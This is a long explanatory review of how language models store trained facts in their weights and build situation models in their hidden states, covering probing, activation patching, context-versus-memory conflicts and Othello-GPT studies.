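# Situation Models in Hidden States and Knowledge in Weights: Finding, Changing and Auditing What a Language Model Represents

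## Knowledge in the weights and a picture of the situation in the hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on two sets of numbers. The weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that the model learns in training and then uses unchanged on every text. The hidden states, or activations, are vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes anew for each text. The two usually carry different information about the world.

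Suppose a chest in a story holds only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although that sentence doesn't mention it, and a continuation in which you take an apple out of it would make no sense. No training document covers this particular chest, so the model has to work out the change from the story. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used this example and reported that hidden states in the language models BART and T5 carry information about such changes. By contrast, a model can complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" even if nothing else in the text reveals the answer, because the fact was in its training data.

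The representation of the chest, key and player that a model builds while reading is a situation model. Weight-stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and can produce without help from the prompt (the input text). Anyone trying to find, change or check what a model represents needs to know which of the two they are dealing with, because a tool made for one may leave the other untouched.

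### How a transformer processes text

Most language models today are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts with a vector that is the sum of one vector for the token itself and one for its position in the text. This vector then passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it, and researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share. Each component takes the current vector as input, computes a result and adds it back in. A hidden state is what the model has computed at one layer and one token, usually the value of the residual stream there.

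A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP layer. Attention moves information between tokens. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query q with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

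output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here the rows of the matrices K and V are the keys and values so far, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. In the story, a head at the word "key" in the second sentence can use this to retrieve information about the chest from the first sentence.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small two-layer network that processes each position independently (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). At the word "key", it has no direct access to the position of "chest". It can use only its own weights and the information attention has already brought to "key", which is why many researchers look for stored facts in these layers. After the last layer, another weight matrix turns the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

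Two restrictions on how attention moves information between tokens affect where a representation can be found. First, a head at layer 3 can draw only on what had been computed at earlier tokens by layer 3, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so the model sometimes has to recompute at a later token what it already computed at a deeper layer of an earlier one. Second, in models that generate text from left to right, a token's hidden states cannot depend on later tokens. The later text in which someone picks up the key therefore cannot update the hidden states at the word "chest" in the opening sentence to show that the chest is empty. That information has to appear at a later token, or the model has to derive it when needed. The second restriction does not apply to the encoders of BART and T5, which Li and colleagues studied, because they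 attend in both directions.

### What remains when the conversation ends

Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the software that runs the model stores their keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them every time. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes keys and values as linear projections of hidden states, meaning that the model multiplies the hidden state by one fixed matrix to get the key and by another to get the value. The cache therefore belongs with the hidden states. It grows with every token, whereas all tokens share the same weights. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) also draws this contrast.

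The cache can become very large. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculated its size for Llama-3-70B, an open model whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. For each token, the cache stores a key and a value in each of 80 layers, for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. That is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes of cache, and a text of a million tokens needs 328 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights.

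A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so they will hold nothing about the chest unless a developer later trains the model on the transcript. The hidden states are discarded when the conversation ends. Cached keys and values can last somewhat longer, because serving software often keeps the cache for the opening stretch of a prompt and reuses it for other requests that begin with the same text, such as a developer's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. Singh counts this technique, prefix caching, as lossless, meaning that it doesn't change the model's output. It saves computation but adds no knowledge. If an application saves a transcript or notes and pastes them into a later prompt, the model has to process the text again and rebuild its situation model. Without that text, the model has no information about the chest, though its weights still encode that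 Paris is the capital of France.

A model can also lose information about the situation partway through a text. Some serving systems save memory by discarding cached tokens that seem unlikely to receive much attention later. Singh notes that this step is irreversible, and that performance drops abruptly on tasks whose answers may depend on any earlier position. A model could lose information about the key in this way even though its weights are unchanged.

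### Where the idea of a situation model comes from

The term "situation model" comes from psychology, where it refers to something in a human reader's mind. Until the early 1980s, as Zwaan and Radvansky recount in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998), many cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 changed that. Johnson-Laird's *Mental models* based both language understanding and reasoning on mental models, and van Dijk and Kintsch's *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* proposed that readers build a situation model of the events and people a text is about. Both books kept the idea that readers also represent the text. AURA Lab's teaching page *Model of Text Comprehension* separates three levels of representation, using a story in which a thief flees and the police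 give chase. A reader soon forgets the exact words, remembers for longer that someone fled and someone pursued, and remembers longest that the police were after the thief because of the theft, a reason the text doesn't state.

An experiment from 1972 shows why psychologists needed the extra level. Bransford, Barclay and Franks had people listen to a sentence about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath "them". Many of these listeners later wrongly believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it". Listeners who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake, although the change of wording was the same. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so both versions describe the same situation, and the listeners had evidently remembered that situation.

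Zwaan and Radvansky also separate situation models from schemas, which represent stereotyped situations. A schema for restaurants covers the usual actors, props and order of events, while a situation model covers one lunch at one restaurant. Readers use schemas to build situation models, and knowledge of a subject can outweigh skill with language. In a study of children who read about a soccer match, third-graders who knew the game well recalled 54% of the ideas in the text, against 42% for seventh-graders who did not. In a language model, general knowledge from training similarly helps to build a picture of one specific text. But unlike human readers, who soon forget the wording, a transformer with a full cache keeps an entry for every token and could in principle go back over the words each time instead of maintaining an up-to-date picture.

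Linguists and philosophers reached a related idea in a different way. In dynamic semantics, which grew out of work by Kamp and Heim in the early 1980s and by Groenendijk and Stokhof around 1991, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to what a hearer knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) gives an example in which the hearer knows nothing about three statements, p, q and r, so there are eight possible combinations of true and false. The announcement "not p" rules out four of them, and "q or not r" rules out one more, leaving three. The set of remaining possibilities is the hearer's information state.

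Li and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They define a situation as a complete specification of every entity's properties and relations, and an information state as the set of situations that fit the text so far. A proposition is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. Before you pick up the key, "the chest contains the key" is true. Afterwards it is false and "the chest is empty" is true, while "the key fits the door" may stay unknown throughout. Picking up the key changes the chest in every situation still under consideration, rather than only ruling some situations out. This framework gives researchers a list of propositions with known truth values against which to check what the hidden states contain.

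### Language models as knowledge bases

The study of what models know from training took its current shape a little earlier. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database of facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA, drew its facts from Wikidata and other collections, and they gave the models no further training. The best model was BERT-large, which has 340 million weights. On a set of everyday factual questions, its ten most likely words included the right answer 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a purpose-built, supervised system had extracted from text. BERT-large did poorly on some relations, particularly those in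 which one subject can have several correct answers.

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, gave the Paris sentence as an example that BERT completed correctly, then asked how many facts a model could store. They trained networks directly on statements from Wikidata and found that a transformer with 125 million weights could memorize one million facts with 95% accuracy, or five million with 79%. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size over the range they tried.

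*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the early work, reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when testers added irrelevant statements or a negation to the prompt, and that some correct answers were guesses from superficial cues in the wording. Additional training on facts made the models much more robust. Petroni and colleagues had noticed that rephrasing a prompt sometimes brought out a fact the original had missed, so they regarded their scores as a lower bound. These figures describe small models from years ago and are now only of historical interest, but the definition is still weak because it relies on behaviour. A correctly filled blank does not show which weights hold the fact, or whether the model retrieved it or guessed.

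### Where information came from and where it is now

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, divide the loose notion of a "world model" into two separate abilities, world knowledge (facts and common sense) and situation tracking (maintaining and updating information about the things in a text). Their case rests partly on evidence from the human brain. People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle to say, or to show with pictures, that pumpkins are usually orange. The brain's language areas do not seem to follow a story beyond the single clause, and a different network follows the story in both films and text. This evidence separates each ability from language but not from the other, and in a transformer the same layers serve both. The paper's poor ratings of language models on both abilities cover systems up to GPT-4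 and are out of date, but its distinction between the abilities is still useful.

The source of a piece of information, either the prompt or training, is different from its current location, either the hidden states or the weights. Saying that situations are in the hidden states and facts are in the weights confuses the two.

| | In the hidden states now | In the weights now |
|---|---|---|
| **Came from the prompt** | The chest is empty | Nothing, unless someone trains the model on the text |
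| **Came from training** | "France", while the model completes "Paris is the capital of" | The link between Paris and France; the procedures for keeping track of chests and keys |

The simple picture fails in the bottom row. To answer the question about Paris, a model has to bring the fact from its weights into the hidden states of that run. After this computation, called recall, a fact from training is represented in the same vectors as the contents of the chest. In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) described how a tool for reading the state of a story from hidden states also worked on names alone. Given only the words "Sundar Pichai", the tool could identify that Pichai works for Google, which the model had learned in training. By altering the hidden state, Andreas's group made GPT-J, a small open model, write about Pichai as an Apple executive. Andreas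 pointed out that the edit affected only that one representation. If the same model is asked who runs Google, in a prompt without Pichai's name, it still answers Pichai, because its weights have not changed.

Besides facts, the weights hold some general procedure, learned in training, for working out what happens when people pick things up. The model needs this procedure to get from "You pick up the key" to a representation of the chest as empty in its hidden states. A change to the weights can therefore damage situation tracking without altering any stored facts, such as those about Paris.

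### Two basic tools: probes and activation patching

Researchers have examined hidden states for decades. In 1991, Elman was plotting how a small network's hidden states changed from word to word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Researchers now use two methods very often.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether the chest is empty, from a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay frozen. If the probe succeeds on new texts and clearly beats the same classifier trained on a control, such as the hidden states of an untrained network, then the model's hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

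A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it detects. It also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together. If everyone in the training stories who walks through a door has just unlocked it, a probe for "unlocked" may be detecting the walking instead. Researchers also keep probes simple, often using a single matrix, because a powerful classifier could learn to work out the answer itself, and researchers would wrongly credit the model. Probing first became popular between 2016 and 2019, and Barez and colleagues still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

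In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts that differ in one respect and copy the hidden state at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves toward the first's, that hidden state carries a difference that affects the output.

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, used the method under the name "interchange intervention". One of their sentence pairs says that Paul tried to call George but someone "wasn't successful", or "wasn't available". The last word decides whether that someone is Paul or George. They measured the model's preference for the right name as a ratio of probabilities, before and after the swap, and divided the first ratio by the second. If the model favours Paul by four to one before the swap and George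 by two to one after it, the effect is 4 ÷ ½ = 8. In the largest ALBERT model, swapping the hidden state at the deciding word had a large effect on the answer in the early layers. The effect began to fade around layer 9. By then the information had moved to other words, and swaps there had started to matter. Swaps between near-synonyms such as "available" and "accessible" had no significant effect, so it is unlikely that just any change of word would have changed the answer.

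Patching gives causal evidence that a probe cannot, but that evidence is limited to the contrast between the two texts and depends on the chosen measure. Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that their ratio can be noisy when both names are very improbable. Because the weights are identical in both runs, a swap does not by itself show where a fact is stored. If copying the hidden states at "Rome" into the sentence about Paris makes the model answer "Italy", the experiment shows that those states are on the causal path from the city to the country, but not which weights supplied the country.

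## Telling whether an answer came from the prompt or from training

Suppose a model reads a passage about Poland and then answers that the capital is Warsaw. It may have copied the name from the passage or recalled it from its weights, and the answer looks the same either way. The simplest way to tell is to change the passage and ask again. This requires no access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect.

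A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts information stored in the model's weights. Researchers usually create one by putting a false statement in the prompt. The model's answer is hard to interpret unless they also test three other versions of the same question.

### Four versions of one question

In the first step, **no context**, the tester asks "What is the capital of Poland?" without a passage. A correct answer has to come from training, unless it is a lucky guess. The questions a model gets right form its known set, and the rest of the test uses only those. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022), an early study of this kind, kept only questions that all five of its models could answer without a passage.

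**Agreeing context.** The next test adds a passage to the prompt that gives the right answer. If accuracy drops, the longer prompt or the answer format is causing errors that will also affect the later results. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found accuracy between 93% and 99% on single-fact questions in the three models they tested this way. They noted that such results can't show which source a model used.

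In the **altered-context** version, the passage says that the capital of Poland is London. The rest is the same as in the agreeing version, so if the model's answer switches from Warsaw to London, it depends on the passage.

**Irrelevant context.** The last passage is on a similar topic but names no capital. It gives the model no rival answer to copy, so if a trained answer from the first condition disappears, the mere presence of text is the cause. Cheng and colleagues put up to four irrelevant documents in front of questions that the models could already answer, and offered "unknown" as an option. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 55% and Qwen2-7B 81%, although they were asked to use their own knowledge as well. OpenAI's o1 did so only 6% of the time. When told to first write down what they knew, all six models in the study chose "unknown"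 less than 5% of the time, so the facts were evidently still in the weights.

Removing the passage is a more reliable way to find a model's trained answer than asking the model to report it separately. *DisentQA* (2022) tested models trained to report it separately, and the answers that were supposed to be independent of the passage still varied with it. These answers were slightly less accurate with a random passage than with none, and much more accurate when the passage contained the right answer.

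### Counting the results

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly without context. When it is given the altered text, 80 of its answers match the text, 12 match the trained answer and 8 match neither. Of the 92 answers that match one or the other, 80 follow the text, or 87%. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, call this ratio the update rate.

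The ratio leaves out the 8 undecided answers, which can be a serious problem when comparing a model before and after a change. Suppose an intervention on the hidden states shifts the counts to 30, 2 and 68. The update rate rises to 94%, even though the model follows the text far less often. Gupta and Gupta found that this kind of distortion had changed one of their own estimates by a factor of four. For interventions, they therefore fix the known set in advance, divide by its full size and report the undecided share separately. Calculated this way, the rate of following the text in the example falls from 80% to 30%.

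If the model gives only 70 of the 100 trained answers when the prompt contains the irrelevant passage, then some of the 88 it stopped giving with the altered text might have been lost even if that text had not suggested a different answer.

### What models do when text and training disagree

Published rates of how often models follow the document differ widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) begins with two of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed it about 96% of the time. Longpre's group had replaced one name with another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

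Jeripity Venkata argues that the literature has mixed up three situations: the model sees a document, the model has already given its own answer when a document contradicts it, or the task specifies which source to use. The study tested all three on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The questions were split into three equal groups by how many Wikipedia views their subjects get. Five models first answered without context, then saw a single sentence asserting a wrong answer. In a two-turn version, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and the contradicting sentence followed as a new source. For 100 of the questions, the study also used prompts that restricted the model to the document or to its own knowledge.

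The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
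| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. Gemini almost always accepted the false sentence, even after giving its own answer, but mostly resisted when told to rely on what it knew, so its deference looks like a default that instructions can override. Because the instruction matters so much, a single "context-following rate" for a model means little without the prompt used to measure it.

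An important weakness of the study is that it did not restrict its main questions to ones the models already answered correctly. Without context, the models were right only 40% (DeepSeek) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the time, so many of the "conflicts" were with wrong answers. This can't explain all of the deference, though. In a one-turn version that reminded the models of their earlier answer, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still followed the false sentence at least 93% of the time when that answer had been correct. DeepSeek gave neither answer in 25.5% of the two-turn cases, so its overall follow rate of 53% corresponds to about 72% of the cases where it gave one of the two.

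Jeripity Venkata also cites Cheng and colleagues for the claim that context, relevant or not, suppresses trained answers in over 60% of cases. But the 60% figure applies only to scientific questions, and the effect of irrelevant text varied greatly between models. Cheng's results support the weaker claim that irrelevant text can suppress a trained answer, at least in models from 2024. *Three Regimes* had no irrelevant-text condition, so it doesn't show how far this still holds for the newer models.

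### Copying and recall inside the model

To see what decides these cases, researchers have looked for components that favour one answer over the other. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used false statements about capital cities. Because each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, one can estimate how far a single head pushes the model towards London rather than Warsaw:

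push towards London = o · w(London) − o · w(Warsaw)

Here o is the vector that the head adds at the last token, and w(London) and w(Warsaw) are the parts of the model's last weight matrix that produce the scores for those two words. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, Yu and colleagues found some heads with consistently positive values, which they called in-context heads, and others with consistently negative values, which they called memory heads.

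They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. Across nearly 63,000 combinations of country and false capital, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that came from training fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model toward answers from training was much harder, and the best attempt raised their share only to 50%. The method also failed on a broader set of facts. The memory head promoted geographical words, so it probably dealt with places rather than with trained knowledge in general.

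Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition of Mechanisms* that some heads favour the trained answer indirectly, by suppressing the false one in the prompt. Given prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 small continued with the false name 96% of the time. Two heads in its last layers supplied about 70% of the total push against the false name. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score, without doing much to raise "Apple". The model had already recalled "Apple" as a candidate, so weakening "Google" could make "Apple" the answer. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false name by five, the share of trained answers rose from 4% to 50%.

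Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialization in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the most influential heads in Llama raised the share of trained answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the effect is spread over more heads in that model or the scoring method misses the heads that matter. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the trained answer in about half of the cases without any intervention, up from 5% with the original wording. Much of the original effect therefore came from the model's tendency to complete a repeated sentence in the same way.

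Two papers also question the division of heads into two kinds. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues that the roles are superposed, meaning that the same components can contribute to both. In experiments described in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions was not simply the sum of their separate effects. Changing one head is therefore an unreliable way to control which source a model uses.

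### A direction that shifts the balance

Another approach is to look for where the model represents the choice between sources. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that combined a false statement, a question and an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it. They then patched activations between prompts that differed only in the instruction, and found that replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer. Next, they searched the hidden state after layer 16 for a single direction that encoded the choice.

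If h is that hidden state and u is the direction, a vector of length one, the intervention is

new h = h − (u · h) u + c u

The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the last replaces it with a chosen amount, c. Minder and colleagues deleted the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 to make the model answer from the text, or −6 to make it answer from training. The trained model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. This suggests that the training made use of something already present in the model. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The method worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when the text changed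 only one step of a calculation.

In a September 2026 audit, Gupta and Gupta examined how training a model to be faithful to its context affects this machinery. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and used the same 1,089 known questions each time. The starting model had an update rate of 56%. Five versions of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to each question, produced rates between 56% and 60%. Four of the five did not directly reward following a false text, so these results don't show how reinforcement learning performs in general. Ordinary training on examples of conflict reached 62%. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reached 65%, and it raised the rate from 59% to 96% on questions resembling its training data.

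The models had changed much less internally. Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for the conflict. In each of the six trained versions they examined this way, seven or eight of the top eight heads were the same as in the starting model. None of them was among the top eight for a comparable pure-recall task.

Before DPO training, they had also computed a direction by taking the model's average hidden state when it followed the text and subtracting its average hidden state when it kept its trained answer. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model's hidden states cut its rate of following the text to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction of the same size. Some of that drop came from an increase in undecided answers. Adding the direction to the starting model's hidden states raised its rate from 46.7% to 56.9%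 on a set of questions where the DPO model reached 75.9%. This was 35% of DPO's gain, without any further training.

In these models, training for faithfulness mostly strengthened a preference that they could already express once the developer had instruction-trained them. The evidence comes only from models with at most 7 billion weights. An answer that follows a text also doesn't show that the model believes the text.

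Gupta and Gupta trained a probe on the hidden states at the layer of their direction to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. Given one answer of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain information about the source, but the probe is wrong too often to establish where a particular answer came from.

### When the test misleads

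A false statement may be too absurd to be a useful test. Jeripity Venkata drew wrong answers at random from the right category, so an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE appeared as the father of Rand Paul, a living American politician. A model that rejects this may be responding to the impossible date, and might well have accepted a plausible name. A substitute can also be too close to the truth, since Ortu and colleagues found that models kept the trained answer more often when the substitute was similar to it in meaning. A good substitute should fit the period and type of the original answer, and the test should include several substitutes.

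A model that answers from the prompt may never have known the fact. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small knew only 5,179 of its 10,000. For the rest, following the prompt didn't show that the model had set aside something it knew. Even a model that answers correctly without context may not know the fact. Many of the questions asked which company made a product such as the "Nintendo DS Lite", whose name contains the answer. Some of Cheng and colleagues' checks offered only "yes", "no" and "unknown", so a model that guessed between the first two would pass half the time. Asking each question in several wordings, without answer options, more reliably identifies the facts a model knows.

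The source of an answer is hardest to identify when the prompt and the training support the same answer, which is also the most common case in practice. Changing the prompt to conflict with the training shows what the model would do in a conflict, but not necessarily what it did when the two agreed. Ortu and colleagues found that the scores of the copied word and the recalled word both rose through the layers. When the two are the same word, copying and recall can both raise its score, so the answer may have no single source.

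Other questions are designed to need both the prompt and training. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the text says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The model has to take the planet from the text and its shape from training. On scientific questions of this type, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 60% of the time when it had the necessary text, compared with 36% when it had no text.

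## Reading the described situation out of hidden states

An answer that clearly depends on the prompt could still come from different representations of what the model has read. After the story about the key, the hidden states might already represent the chest as empty, or they might record only that someone picked up a key from it, so that the model has to infer that the chest is empty when asked. Researchers investigate this by training probes.

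Researchers first write the situation as a list of propositions with known truth values, such as "the chest is empty". Then they choose which hidden states to read, for example those at the word "chest" after a particular layer. They train a simple probe to predict the truth values from these states and compare it with baselines that don't use the trained model. If the probe does much better, they alter the hidden states so that the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the model's output changes to match.

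### Beakers and text games

Li and colleagues established the approach in 2021 using two kinds of text, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld is a program that generates text adventure games with rooms, doors, chests and keys. Some propositions about a game are unknown because the player may not have explored everything. The researchers trained BART and T5 to continue these texts, then froze the weights and trained the probe.

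The probe needs a vector for each proposition as well as one for the entity it concerns. Li and colleagues ran a sentence stating the proposition through the same model and averaged its hidden states to get a vector e. They averaged the hidden states at the entity's mentions in the story to get h. For TextWorld, the probe then computed

score = eᵀ W h + b

with a separate learned matrix W and number b for each of the labels "true", "false" and "unknown", and chose the label with the highest score. The Alchemy probe was similar, but chose the most likely contents for each beaker. It read h from the opening description of the beaker, before any of the instructions. This works only because the encoders of BART and T5 attend in both directions.

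The table gives the percentage of complete states, and of single entities (or pairs of entities), for which the probe or baseline got everything right.

| | Alchemy, complete states | Alchemy, single beakers | TextWorld, complete states | TextWorld, single entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without the extra training | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
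| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The scores for single entities look much less impressive next to the baselines. Someone who ignored all the instructions would still be right about 62.7% of the beakers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that any method could do with the full input:

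share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the best baseline in each column as a rough floor and 100% as the ceiling, the T5 probe recovers about 30% of the gap between them for beakers and 83% for TextWorld entities. A probe's score can also drop because the ceiling drops. In one of Garg's experiments on small transformers, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The probe still recovered about 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

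The BART probe's errors give better evidence that the hidden states reflect changes. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that stayed the same and 44.6% of those that changed. It therefore got more than half of the changed beakers right, while assuming no change would get all of them wrong. But its error rate rose quickly, from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

### When the text or the probe supplies the answer

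A probe can also succeed by matching words. "You close the chest" shares the word "close" with "the chest is closed", so a probe might get this proposition right even if the model doesn't represent the chest's state. In Alchemy, a true proposition repeats the opening description only if the beaker hasn't changed, so the no-change baseline already accounts for this overlap. In TextWorld, only about half of the actions share words with any proposition. Word overlap therefore can't explain all of the results.

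This problem is more serious in some later work. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to read spatial relations almost perfectly from Llama-3.2-3B. But their prompts stated the relations, as in "The cup is above the table", so the model had nothing to infer. They also reported that the model represents "above" and "below" as opposite directions, but at layer 24 the two were 63 degrees from exact opposites in the full hidden state. The gap fell to 12 degrees only after the researchers reduced the hidden state to a few dimensions.

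Garg checked several published probes by training classifiers on the text alone. On statements comparing two numbers, such a classifier told true from false 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success on those statements means little. Trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the classifier did no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. A text-only classifier also predicted the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of Llama-2-Chat's users about as well as the probes did, because the role-played conversations were full of clues. Testing a probe on texts worded differently from its training texts is a simple way to check whether it relies on clues in the wording.

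A powerful probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the hidden states, it got 53.5% of complete Alchemy states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe on BART. Either the hidden states contain much more information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the decoder computed the final state from the instructions. The decoder scored 0% on an untrained network, but it could still have done the computation, because a trained network could make the instructions easier to read without carrying them out.

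### Swapping one beaker

To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same opening description. The first text ended with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and the second with an instruction to empty the second beaker. They then replaced the first text's hidden states at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. If the hidden states at each beaker's description encode its updated contents, the model should now continue as if both beakers were empty, and give no instruction to drain, pour from or mix either one.

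After the transplant, T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% using the first text's own hidden states and 29.1% using the second's. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The text that received the transplant contained no instruction to drain the second beaker, so the transplanted vectors from that beaker's description must have carried information about what happened to it later.

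The experiment used simple texts generated from templates. Even without a swap, about 7% of T5's continuations for one text and 13% for the other used a beaker that the text had just emptied. Li and colleagues could not tell whether errors like these came from a wrong representation or from a failure to use a correct one.

### Othello-GPT

Board games allow a stricter test, because the rules determine the complete state after every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello. Placing a disc in Othello flips every line of enemy discs enclosed between it and another of the player's own discs. A move can therefore change squares that the transcript doesn't mention, much as picking up the key empties the chest. The model was trained only on lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", with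 no information about the board or the rules.

Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't simply memorized the games. When it was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

A linear probe trained to label each square as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A two-layer probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that this more powerful probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. But on an untrained network, the same kind of two-layer probe was still wrong about 26% of the time, so it couldn't reconstruct the board from just any record of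 the moves.

The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers picked a square and adjusted the hidden state at the last move in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this in each later layer because the model partly restored the original board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position (illegal moves included or legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

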